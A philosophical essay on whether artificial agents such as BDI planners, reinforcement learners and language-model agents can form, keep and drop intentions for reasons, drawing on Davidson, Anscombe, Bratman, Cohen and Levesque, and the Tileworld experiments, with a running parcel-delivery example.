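# Intentions and responsiveness to reasons in artificial agents

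## Intention, judgment and reason: the terms of the question

An intention is a state that settles an agent on a course of action and guides its conduct and further planning. People form intentions for reasons and usually give them up for reasons too. For example, a traveller who intends to catch a train drops that intention when she hears that the train is not running. Philosophers of action have studied this link since the 1950s, mostly in humans. Engineers now build software that books, schedules and buys things over many steps, which raises the question of whether an artificial agent could form, keep and drop intentions because of what it judges there is reason to do.

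Suppose an agent arranges deliveries. At noon it decides to send a parcel by the night train. At four o'clock it learns that the railway has cancelled the train, and it drops the plan. At six the recipient writes that she no longer wants the parcel. This description is uncontroversial if the agent is a human dispatcher, but if it is a program, it is disputable whether it decides or learns anything, and whether it dropped the plan *because of* the news.

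The two pieces of news call for different changes. The cancellation removes a means, but the parcel still has to arrive, so the agent has reason to look for a van. The recipient's message removes the end, so the agent no longer has reason to use a train or a van. If it responded to her message by booking a van for the morning, it would have dropped the night train but missed that it had reason to give up the delivery.

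### Because of the news, and not merely after it

Donald Davidson opened his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" by asking how a reason is related to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's reason for it (Hieronymi 2011, *Reasons for Action*). He answered that the explanation is causal. Someone can have several reasons for doing what she does and yet act on only one of them, and Davidson thought that only a causal account could identify which one she acted on (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Herbert Davidson*).

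The delivery agent shows why something like this is needed. Suppose its memory is erased every day at five, and the four o'clock notice has no effect on it. The plan disappears after the notice arrives, but it would have disappeared anyway, so the notice does not explain why it did.

Causation alone is not enough, however. Suppose the notice contains a character the software cannot process, so the program crashes and restarts with an empty schedule. The notice caused the plan to disappear, and the plan would have survived without it, but the agent did not drop the plan for the reason that the train was cancelled. A notice confirming that the train would run on time would also have erased the plan if it had contained the same character.

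Davidson supplied the human counterpart, which Brewer retells. An exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. She realises that letting go would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire gave her a reason to let go, and they caused her to let go, but she did not do it for that reason. Philosophers call this causal deviance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some think no causal account of intentional action can solve the problem, while others hope to solve it by describing how a state guides behaviour rather than merely setting it off.

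So at least two things must be true of the delivery agent. The news must affect whether the agent keeps its plan, and it must do so because it is relevant to the plan, not because of some accident of format or timing. In a person, this usually happens through judgment. She concludes that there is no longer any point in going ahead, and with that her intention lapses. Whether anything in a machine could play the same role is a large part of the question.

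### Intention against desire, belief and prediction

Desires can conflict without any fault in the agent. A dispatcher may want both the cheapest route and the fastest, and go on wanting both after she has chosen. Only her choice settles which route she will take. Michael Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as commitments to partial plans, argues that even the strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not commit the agent to acting.

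Intention differs from belief in another way, usually described as a difference in *direction of fit*. The idea goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the shopper's list does not match his basket, and nothing else has gone wrong, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective's list does not match, the mistake is in the list, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he corrects it by changing what he has written.

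Suppose a delivery office's schedule and tracking log both list a parcel for the night train, but a clerk puts it on a van by mistake. The log is now wrong and should be corrected. The schedule is not wrong in that way, since the error lay in the loading. Beliefs are like the log and intentions are like the schedule, a difference known as direction of fit. This difference does not separate intentions from desires. Kissine (2007), setting out John Searle's version of the idea, groups the two together because in both cases a failure of fit lies with the world and not with the mind. Intentions differ from desires in that they involve commitment.

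In 1994, Michael Smith came close to offering a test for distinguishing belief from desire that one could run on a machine. Roughly, when someone's senses present *p* to her as false, her belief that *p* tends to disappear, but her desire that *p* tends to survive and to move her to make *p* true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could require that she take the appearance to be accurate, but that already credits her with a belief, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Nor do desires always survive such evidence. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting this when it starts losing.

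Intentions make the problem worse. Sobel and Copp point out that a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out the intention to go there, so beliefs are not the only states that disappear under pressure. The night train example is similar. If the agent observes at five o'clock on an ordinary day that the parcel is not yet on the train, its intention should persist and lead it to get the parcel loaded. If it observes that there is no train, it should drop the intention. Identifying the kind of state therefore requires knowing which mismatches remove it and what the agent does about the others, not only whether it persists. Anscombe's own contrast, which Sobel and Copp read as normative, concerns where the mistake lies, which is harder to determine from a machine's behaviour.

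The same sentence can express an intention or a prediction. "The parcel will go by the night train" could be a dispatcher's intention, or a prediction from a statistical program that has processed ten years of shipping records. Anscombe distinguished the two by their justification, if any. The program's prediction rests on evidence that most parcels of that size went by train. The dispatcher's reason is that the train arrives before the shop opens, which counts in favor of sending the parcel that way but is not evidence that it will travel on that train.

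Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", which suggests that intending does include believing. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention describes someone who intends to post the bills on the way to work but does not believe that he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. Even those who take intention to be a kind of belief add something, such as a power to guide action, to distinguish it from a mere prediction about oneself.

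Some of Anscombe's followers dissent more radically, denying that intending is a mental state at all. On their view, someone who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already under way towards visiting it, however faintly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention offers as a counterexample a person who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning. She still intends to take the shortest route, though she is hardly on her way home by it. Most philosophers of action treat intention as a state. If the dissenters are right, though, anyone who searches inside a machine for an item to label "the intention" is looking for the wrong sort of thing.

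Confusing *intentionality* with *intention* is a purely verbal mistake, but it does a good deal of harm. Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean aboutness, the power of a mental state to represent or stand for something. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears, loves and intentions all have intentionality, but an intention is a specific kind of state with a distinctive role in bringing about action. A researcher who showed that some state inside a delivery program was about the night train would have shown that the state has intentionality, but not that it is an intention, since a belief about the train or a fear of missing it would also be about the train.

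### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

"Reason", like "intention", is ambiguous. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not the agent knows of it. Suppose the railway cancels the train at half past three and the agent receives the notice at four. During that half hour, the agent already has a normative reason to drop the plan but cannot act on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. If the agent drops the plan at four in the light of the cancellation, the cancellation is both a normative and a motivating reason. An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why the agent acted, including things the agent did not consider. The railway sends out its notices on the hour, which explains why the agent dropped the plan at four and not earlier, but the agent did not take this into account.

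The three kinds of reason are easiest to distinguish when the agent has made a mistake. The standard case, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity cannot favour killing her (and it is doubtful that infidelity could ever favour murder). Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Similarly, suppose the four o'clock notice is an error and the night train is running after all. No cancellation counts against the plan, but the agent drops it in light of a supposed cancellation, and the fact that it accepted a false notice explains why. Philosophers have long disputed whether a motivating reason in such a case is a fact, a mental state or a represented content.

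An agent can also do what the reasons favour without doing it for those reasons. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may be a good idea because it will reduce child obesity, but that is not why she introduces it. A delivery agent might likewise cancel the delivery after the recipient's message, but only because its owner collects a fee on every cancelled order.

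Most normative reasons can also be outweighed by others. If the recipient no longer wants the parcel, that is a reason not to send it, but if the parcel contains court papers that the sender must serve by morning, the sender may have stronger reason to send it. Responding correctly to reasons therefore sometimes means keeping a plan despite a reason to drop it.

Some philosophers hold that a fact bears on what an agent ought to do only if it falls within the agent's perspective. Others distinguish what the agent ought to do given all the facts from what it ought to do given what it knows or believes. The fair way to judge whether an agent responds to reasons is by the narrower standard, which considers only the facts within its perspective. By that standard, the program did not fail to respond to a reason in the half hour before the notice arrived, because it had no means of discovering the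 cancellation.

This vocabulary distinguishes goals from motivating reasons. If a dispatcher chooses a train to get a parcel to its destination by morning, that delivery is her goal, while her motivating reason is the consideration that the train arrives at six. The difference matters for machines because a designer can give a system an objective without giving it any considerations to act on.

### Kinds of artificial agent

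Engineers could build the delivery agent in different ways, the most transparent of which is a program with explicit plans. Its programmer writes a table of the tasks the program has taken on, with the steps for each, and rules for revising the table. One row assigns the parcel to the night train. One rule deletes a row when its train is removed from the timetable, and another deletes every row for an order the customer has cancelled. Anyone who has the code can identify the plan and the rule that removed it. But the code does not settle whether the row is an intention or just an entry the programmer chose to call one.

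A system trained by reinforcement learning need not contain such a table. It tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps a point for each parcel that arrives on time, less the cost of carriage. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a mapping from the system's inputs to its actions, often stored as millions of numerical weights. After enough simulated cancellations, such a system may switch to the van as soon as the train is cancelled. But it may not have committed itself to the night train at noon. It could be working out the best next action afresh at every moment, and kept selecting the night train until four o'clock. Or training may have produced a lasting inner state that holds the choice of train fixed while the system makes the other arrangements. On a day without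 disruptions, an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

The language model agent is the newest of these designs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that a language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a vast body of text and code. They then train it on examples of prompts and good responses, and on responses that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. To turn the model into an agent, they run it in a loop with tools and memory. The model writes a next step, and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by querying a timetable or placing a booking. The software then returns the result to the model with the notes so far, and the cycle repeats. In this design, the plan might be a sentence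 in the notes, a pattern in the network's internal activity, or both, and the two need not agree. The sentence "I will send it by the night train" might express an intention, forecast what the system will do, or be only a likely continuation of the text.

Real systems mix these designs. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a language model agent can keep its plans in a table much like the programmer's. Calling a system an agent also doesn't settle whether it has intentions. Millière and Buckner describe Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help to achieve a goal over multiple steps, and they think that many systems built on language models arguably qualify. This condition is weaker than having intentions, since the reinforcement learner that settles on nothing at noon could meet it.

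### What is possible, what exists, and what would show it

Disputes about machine intention often confuse whether any machine could have intentions that respond to reasons with whether present systems have them. An argument that no machine could have them must rest on something about machines in general. Someone might hold, for example, that only a conscious being can intend and that consciousness depends on a living, metabolic body. Both premises are contested, but together they would rule out intentions in all three delivery agents without any need to examine them. A more popular but much weaker argument is that a language model is trained to predict the next token, so it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot intend anything. Millière and Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy. Language models also go through later stages of training, and the objective that shaped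 a system does not fully describe what the system does.

Even if a machine could have such intentions, it may be that no existing machine does. That depends on what training has produced, which people have to find out by studying trained systems. A finding that today's systems lack such intentions would still leave open whether a different design could have them. Millière and Buckner make the same distinction between what is possible and what existing systems do when they discuss reasoning. They report suggestive evidence that models of the current type can meet the less demanding standards "in principle, if not in practice".

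How we define intention also affects what counts as evidence for it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that if a system plainly answers questions, we are entitled to credit it with the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. On their view, ordinary conversation is evidence of intention. For someone who takes an intention to be an inner state with a particular role, conversation is at best weak evidence, and the evidence has to include what happens inside the system. Two researchers can therefore watch the same delivery agent and disagree about what they have seen because they define intention differently.

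Behaviour can overstate or understate a subject's ability. Psychologists distinguish *performance*, how well a subject does on a task, from *competence*, the underlying ability, and Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models. A model may succeed because the test resembles its training data, or fail because of some demand unrelated to the ability in question. They recommend controlled experiments with new material, together with interventions on the network itself. In their example, a pattern of activity carries the information that a sentence's subject is plural. If removing that information makes the model get the verb wrong, then the model was using it.

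The same approach applies to the night train. The agent dropped its plan once, at four o'clock, but it would also have done so if its memory had been emptied or it had crashed. An experimenter would learn more by sending a notice in the same format about a different train, which should not change the plan, and then sending the real cancellation in unfamiliar wording, which should make the agent drop it. An experimenter who could find the internal state that represents the cancellation could also remove it and see whether the agent still looked for a van.

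## Intention as commitment to a plan, in people and in programs

An older view in the philosophy of action, encouraged by Davidson's early work on reasons as causes, explains intention with beliefs and desires alone. For example, a dispatcher books the night train because she wants a parcel to arrive by morning and believes that the train will get it there. On this view, to add that she *intends* to use the train seems only to repeat that this desire outweighed her others and that she expects to act on it. If so, a machine that represents the world and ranks outcomes already has everything it needs to form intentions.

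Bratman (1984) rejected this reduction in *Two Faces of Intention*, arguing that intentions are mental states in their own right and should be studied in the period between deciding and acting, which may last minutes or years.

### What changes when someone decides

Bratman (1990) uses an afternoon basketball game to distinguish desire from intention, in a passage that Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote in their lecture slides on software agents. His desire to play "must vie with my other relevant desires" before he settles on what to do. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes he simply goes to play.

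The dispatcher's day follows the same pattern. At five to twelve she may already prefer the night train to every other option and still be comparing prices. At noon she decides on the train, though she may like it no more than before. When a colleague mentions another carrier at one o'clock, she doesn't reconsider. She now has to work out how to get the parcel to the station by eight. When someone asks to borrow the van at half past seven, she says no without comparing the two uses, because lending it would wreck her plan. Her intention settles what she will do, makes her less likely to reconsider, requires her to work out the means and rules out options that conflict with it.

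A defender of the reduction can reply that desires could do all this. Perhaps she also wants not to waste the afternoon on second thoughts, and wants the parcel at the station because she wants it on the train. But intentions must meet standards that desires need not. It is no mistake to have conflicting desires, but if she intends both to use the van at half past seven and to lend it out then, and knows that there is only one van, she has made a mistake and must change something. She has also made a mistake if she intends to use the train, believes that she has to book by three, and never forms an intention to book. One could define a special class of desires that must be consistent with one another, lead to planning and resist review, but those desires would just be intentions.

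People need intentions because they have little time to think and must coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later actions. Bridewell summarises the benefits in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*. An intention stores the result of deliberation, so a choice made now can govern an action much later. The person who has the intention, and others who know of it, can also make plans that depend on it. For example, someone who intends to buy bread today can plan to make a sandwich tomorrow.

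### When nothing favours either option

Suppose two night trains leave within minutes of each other, one from platform 3 and one from platform 9, and they cost the same and arrive at the same time. The dispatcher has excellent reason to send the parcel on one of them but no reason to prefer either. If she had to judge one option better before she could form an intention, the parcel would stay in the office. Instead, she just picks one. Planners settle in advance on options that their beliefs and desires leave open, and Bratman used this as an argument against reducing intentions to beliefs and desires.

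After picking platform 3, she phones the porter and says to go there. From then on she has a reason to stick with platform 3, since changing would mean finding the porter again. She had no such reason between the pick and the phone call, but she already intended to use platform 3, which is why she sent the porter there. A defender of the reduction could insist that her desire for platform 3 must have been slightly stronger all along, but the only evidence for this is the choice it is supposed to explain.

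The argument is modest, since the dispatcher did judge the platform 3 train good enough and lacked only the judgment that it was better. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, goes much further and holds that people have a distinctive capacity for choice and can be committed to an end they do not endorse as good or worth pursuing. Tie cases don't require a claim that strong, but they do mean that an arbitrary choice is not a failure to respond to reasons. The reasons rule out the slow van and the cancelled service but do not decide between the options that remain.

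Programs run into the same difficulty. In the logic of *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), an agent that intends a single basic action will attempt it, but an agent with several actions open to it cannot act intentionally until it has chosen one. Rao and Georgeff suggest either treating deliberation as another action the agent can choose or letting the agent pick arbitrarily, for example by using a random number.

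What the program does after the pick matters more. If it keeps the result, it sends the porter to platform 3 and leaves him there. If it recalculates every minute and draws a new number each time, the porter keeps walking between platforms. Ties could therefore help to show whether a system trained by reinforcement learning has committed itself to a train. An experimenter could give it two equal trains, wait for it to choose, and then swap their order in the timetable. A system that always takes the first of the best options would switch trains, while one that had committed itself would not. The swap would have to come before the porter moved, because his position would give even an uncommitted system a reason to stay with platform 3.

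### Cohen and Levesque's definition

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to define commitment exactly by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Like the reductionists, they built intention out of beliefs and goals, but they added time. On their account, whether a goal is an intention depends on how long the agent keeps it and what it takes to end it.

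Their logic represents the ways things might go as possible courses of events. An agent believes whatever holds in every course that its information leaves open. From among those courses it chooses some, and its goals are whatever holds in every course it has chosen. A goal in this sense is already more than a desire, since an agent's goals must be consistent with one another and with its beliefs. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition of a *persistent goal* in this notation. An agent x has a persistent goal that p when all of the following hold:

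- BEL(x, ¬p): the agent believes that p is not true now.
- GOAL(x, LATER p): it has the goal that p should become true later.
- BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)): if it ever ceases to have this goal, it will first have come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

Under the belief clause, an agent cannot be committed, in this sense, to bringing about something she thinks is already true. The goal clause represents her choice. The BEFORE clause adds commitment by letting her give up the goal only if it has been achieved or is impossible.

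The BEFORE clause concerns the agent's future, which has odd results. Creel observes that an agent need not be aware of the clause, so it can be wrong about its own commitments. The delivery agent whose memory is erased every day at five also loses the goal of delivering the parcel without first believing that the parcel has arrived or never will. By the definition, it therefore had no persistent goal at noon, even if it booked, telephoned and planned until five just as an agent with a better memory would. Most people would rather say that it was committed until five and then forgot.

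Intending to do something is a persistent goal of a particular kind. Where *a* is an action, the definition runs:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark signals a test, so the formula describes an agent committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. The belief condition excludes accidents. Suppose the agent intends to send the parcel by the night train but puts it in a crate it believes is going elsewhere, and the crate goes on the night train. The agent has sent the parcel by that train without doing what it intended. Cohen and Levesque define intending a state of affairs, such as the parcel's being in Leeds by morning, separately. The agent must believe that it will do something to bring about that state, but need not yet be sure which plan will succeed.

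The definition also explains why people do not intend everything they foresee. The agent may know that its parcel will take the last space on the train without having a persistent goal that the train be full. If another customer cancels and a space opens up, the agent need not try to fill it. Creel adds that the solution is imperfect, as Cohen and Levesque admit.

Munindar Singh, whose criticisms Creel reports, found more serious faults. Cohen and Levesque prove that p will eventually come true if an agent has a persistent goal that p, is never wrong when it believes something about p, and will not come to think p impossible before dropping the goal. Singh supposed that his goal was for Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, to be on top of Mount Everest. Singh could meet all the conditions without acting, because the definition of a persistent goal does not require the agent to do anything.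 The theorem would then imply that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them tries to bring it about. This result depends partly on an assumption that nobody keeps an unachieved goal for ever. The goal must therefore end, and since the agent will not drop it as impossible, it can end only when p is achieved.

Writers on today's software agents are concerned with a similar gap. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, which is about AI assistants, Ferreira (2026) credits this tradition with showing that agency needs durable commitments. But he points out that a standing intention can lie dormant or be deferred, and that it does not determine when to act on it.

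Singh's more technical objection concerns repeated actions. Suppose a courier rings the bell, gets no answer and decides to ring again. Under the definition, she can't intend to, because a persistent goal requires her to believe that the thing is not yet done, and she has just done it. Creel solves this by having agents intend an action together with an outcome that it has not yet produced. The courier intends to ring so that someone comes to the door, which her first ring failed to achieve. In this version, the action's purpose becomes part of what the agent intends.

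### Commitments with a condition

The persistent goal as defined so far describes a fanatical agent, one that gives up a goal only on success or impossibility. Such an agent would respond to the cancelled train, but when the recipient writes at six o'clock that she no longer wants the parcel, it would carry on, since the delivery is still possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a relativised version. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, state it with an extra condition q, which they describe as "simply a reason" the agent may have for keeping the goal. Under the persistence clause, the agent x can then also drop the goal once it believes that q is false, written BEL(x, ¬q).

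Levesque and colleagues mostly use the condition to link a means to an end. For example, at noon the delivery agent might be committed to the parcel arriving by morning, on condition that the recipient wants it. It might also intend to send the parcel by the night train, on condition that it still has that goal.

The agent makes the right changes in the right order. At four the cancellation arrives, and the agent now believes that it will never send the parcel by that train, so it drops its intention to use the train. It stays committed to the parcel's arrival because it believes neither that the parcel has arrived nor that it can't arrive, and it still believes that the recipient wants it. So it looks for a van and forms an intention to book one, on the same condition as before. At six it reads the recipient's message. The condition on the delivery is now false, so the agent drops that goal.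 It can also drop its intention to book the van, which was only for the delivery.

However, the logic guarantees only the change at four. Goals must be consistent with beliefs, so an agent that believes it will never send the parcel by the night train cannot keep that goal. At six, the persistence clause forbids the agent to drop the delivery *before* it believes that the condition is false, but does not restrict what the agent does afterwards. An agent that read the message, believed it, and booked the van anyway would satisfy every clause. A designer who wants the agent to give up the delivery has to add a rule requiring it.

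If the designer adds the rule, there is a fair case that the agent has responded to a reason, even though someone set the response in advance. The change depends on a belief about what the recipient wants, so the same news in other words would have the same effect, and a message about a different order would have none. No such belief was involved when the program crashed on an unreadable character. People also fix conditions in advance. Someone who decides at breakfast to walk to work unless it rains, and takes the bus when it does, has acted for a reason, though she did the thinking earlier.

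But she chose the condition because she saw what rain has to do with walking. The formula does not require q to be relevant in this way. Levesque and colleagues call it an "escape clause" in one place, and mention an expiry date as something it might contain. A programmer could equally make the delivery conditional on the order number being even. The agent would then abandon the delivery if the number changed to an odd one, just as promptly as if the recipient had changed their mind.

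A single condition cannot be outweighed, either. If the parcel contains court papers, an agent whose only condition is that the recipient wants it would stop when it should go on. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues concede that it would be better to let priorities evolve, so that an agent could drop a goal that conflicted with a more important one. That would help with the court papers, provided the agent already ranked legal duties above customers' wishes, but not with a consideration that nobody had listed or ranked, such as a notice that the parcel's battery could catch fire.

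A condition fixed in advance is therefore only as sensitive to reasons as the thinking that went into fixing it. The link between means and end is the most favourable case, because the agent supplies the condition itself. If it chose a van in order to get a parcel to the recipient, the same reasoning shows that the van is pointless once the delivery is cancelled. For the agent's final ends, someone else has usually worked out the condition.

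### The control loop

While logicians were refining these definitions, engineers reached a similar view of intention through practical work. In *BDI Agents* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1995) discuss an air traffic management program, then on trial at Sydney airport, that had to sequence arriving aircraft while the wind changed. Decision theory recommends choosing again whenever the situation changes, but choosing takes time, during which the wind may shift again. A conventional program runs to the end without checking whether it is still worth running, so it may follow a sequence that no longer makes sense. To avoid both problems, the air traffic program has to store the course of action it has chosen, so that it can keep to it by default and review it now and then. Rao and Georgeff call this stored component the system's intentions.

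Bratman himself had helped to design such an architecture in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988). It was meant for an agent that could work out means to its ends, weigh competing options and combine the two kinds of reasoning, all in limited time. An online summary of the design, *Bratman, Israel and Pollack*, lists four data structures: a library of plans, and explicit representations of beliefs, desires and intentions. New options have to pass a filter, which by default discards any that conflict with the agent's current plans. An override lets some conflicting options through, and the agent then reconsiders its plans. If a courier offers at five o'clock to take the parcel at once for free, the filter would normally discard the offer, but an override might let through any offer that saves more than a set sum. The override has to be crude,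 because a test that took everything into account would take as long as the deliberation it was supposed to save.

Rao and Georgeff's program runs a cycle that fits on a few lines:

1. List the options that recent events have opened up.
2. Deliberate, and select some of them.
3. Add the selected options to the stored intentions.
4. Carry out a step.
5. Take in new events.
6. Drop whatever has succeeded and whatever has become impossible, and begin again.

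The program can reconsider its plan at two points in this cycle. The routine check in the last step catches the cancelled train but not the recipient's message, because the delivery has neither succeeded nor become impossible. Her message enters as a new event, and it affects the plan only if the program turns it into an option, such as cancelling the order, and the deliberation then selects that option. A program of this kind therefore detects the loss of a means with almost no extra programming, but responds to the loss of an end only if a programmer has provided for it. The same asymmetry appeared in the logic.

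How readily an agent gives up its intentions is a design choice, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish three policies. If the agent intends both to deliver the parcel and to use the train, it would act as follows under each policy.

| Commitment | Keeps an intention until | After the cancellation | After the recipient's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps trying for the train | keeps trying for the train |
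| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | drops the train, looks for a van | goes on looking for a van |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | drops the train, looks for a van | drops the delivery, if the message changes its goals |

They also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. The recipient's message can make the difference it should only if the agent is open-minded about its ends, and even then the definition leaves open what would change the agent's goals.

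### How often it pays to reconsider

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulated world for studying it. An agent moves about a grid, carrying tiles to holes and avoiding obstacles, while objects appear and vanish at a rate the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for managing deliberation would depend on the environment. In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish the current plan before they reconsider, with *cautious* ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. How well each did depended on how fast the world changed, how much the agent could find out and how reliably its actions worked.

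Pollack thought the original Tileworld gave agents too little to deliberate about, so she repeated the experiment in a richer version. Agents also had to keep themselves fuelled and could build stockpiles, and a tile of the right shape earned more points than one of the wrong shape. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, she compared fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, running 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one square. The agents ranged from one that stopped to weigh every change it perceived to one that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

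The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed, and the difference was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates of change. It was not significant at the slowest rate because scores varied too much from trial to trial, since an agent sometimes completed every task it was given. It was also not significant at the fastest rate, where both agents failed at nearly every task.

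The advantage of commitment was largest at middling speeds. When little changes, an agent loses little by stopping to think about each new option. As the pace rises, it loses more with each pause, so an agent that doesn't pause gains an advantage. At still higher speeds that advantage shrinks, because an agent completes only a small share of the tasks on offer and each one it ignores matters more. The cautious agent never overtook the committed one at the speeds Pollack tried. She also found that beyond a certain point in either direction, making an agent still more or less committed hardly changed its score.

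These results bear on what counts as responding to reasons. A well-designed agent with a filter will sometimes ignore a consideration that it would have acted on if it had stopped to think. The free courier at five o'clock, for example, may have been the better choice. But if ignoring such offers does more good than harm over a thousand afternoons, the agent is not defective for ignoring this one, and neither is a busy dispatcher. Counting every missed reason as a failure would mean requiring agents to reconsider everything, and the agent that did so performed worst in Pollack's experiment.

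However, points scored over many trials measure policies, and people may justify individual decisions in another way. Bratman later conjectured that the design of an artificial planner could rest on what he calls an unrestricted two-tier consequentialism, which roughly means judging habits of reconsideration by their results and single decisions by the habits. He preferred a more restricted theory for reflective human planners. The Tileworld experiments fit his proposal for artificial planners well. They measure when reconsidering a plan improves an agent's score, but not whether an agent that drops its plan after reconsidering does so because of a good reason.

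### Intentions, or data structures with that name

The case for saying that these programs have intentions rests on what the stored item does, whatever a programmer calls it. Once the delivery program has put the night train in its table, that row settles which train the parcel takes, keeps the program from reconsidering unless something reopens the question, makes it look for a way to get the parcel to the station, and blocks requests for the van at half past seven. If someone deletes the row, all of this stops. Bratman distinguished intention from desire by these functions. Anyone who thinks that a mental state is defined by its function should accept that the row is an intention, or at least a simple one. The computer scientist John McCarthy offered a similar standard, which Creel quotes with approval. He held that we may ascribe intentions to a machine when the ascription gives the same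 information about the machine that it would give about a person. If station staff hear that the program intends to use the night train, they know what to expect, just as they would if a firm's dispatcher intended to use it.

The most direct reply is that the row does too little. Bridewell grants that programs in the BDI tradition capture some features of intention, but says that their terms are "not nearly as rich" as the ordinary ones. He draws on experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, who found that people expect skill and awareness in intentional action. A beginner who aims at the bullseye and hits it once is lucky. A woman who means to give away a coat, and takes a box to a charity shop without knowing that her mother has put the coat in it, has not donated the coat intentionally. Bridewell also describes intentions as guiding action at several levels, from a distant plan down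 to the movement of a hand, and as directing attention to whatever is relevant to the plan. A person who finds a door locked looks for another way in, learns to pick the lock or asks for help.

Not all of this counts against the program. The beginner intended to hit the bullseye but lacked the skill to make the hit intentional, so a program's clumsiness can't show that it intends nothing. Awareness, in the limited sense that Bridewell suggests, is the ability to report which intentions one is carrying out, which a program can do by printing its table. It would be harsh to require an agent whose work consists of sending messages to guide action down to the movement of a hand. The locked door is a better test, because a program that can only choose among the plans in its library will stop once it has tried them all. But this is a difference of degree, since some people also give up quickly.

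A deeper objection is that the row may not be about a train at all. The name "night-train" means something to the programmer, but if she changed it to "item-47" throughout, the program would run exactly as before. The definitions in logic don't help here, because they describe an agent's beliefs and goals in terms of possible courses of events, and, as Creel notes, nothing in a program's architecture corresponds to these. The defender's best answer is that the row is connected to trains through the messages the program receives from the railway and the bookings it sends back, and that renaming it doesn't change those connections. How convincing this is depends on one's theory of representation, and the same dispute would arise for the program's beliefs. Some researchers don't look for a stored item. In *Towards Responsible AI*, for instance, Cano Córdoba (2025) calculates a measure of intention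 from how an agent behaves.

The weakest part of the case that these programs have intentions is how they respond to reasons. They do well as planners, since they commit to plans, work out means, keep their plans consistent and give up means that have failed. It would be stubborn to deny that these are intentions merely because someone wrote the code. But the program drops the delivery because "recipient no longer wants it" is on a list of things that end deliveries. It has no way of working out that a fire risk belongs on the list too, or that court papers are an exception. Language models may have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In Ferreira's view, such a model can reason fluently without maintaining durable commitments, so it might see at once why a burning battery matters and still have no settled plan to change in response.

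## Judgment: forming and dropping an intention because of what one concludes

A dispatcher who reads that the battery in a parcel could catch fire needs no list of things that end deliveries. She concludes that she shouldn't send it, and with that she stops intending to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used this link between concluding and intending to pick out a whole class of mental states, which he called *judgment-sensitive attitudes*. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, quote his 1998 definition, which has two parts:

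- An ideally rational person would come to have the attitude whenever she judged that there were sufficient reasons for it.
- In such a person, the attitude would "extinguish" when she judged that reasons of the appropriate kind did not support it.

One can form or drop both beliefs and intentions because of what one concludes. The appropriate reasons for a belief are evidence, while those for an intention are considerations in favour of acting.

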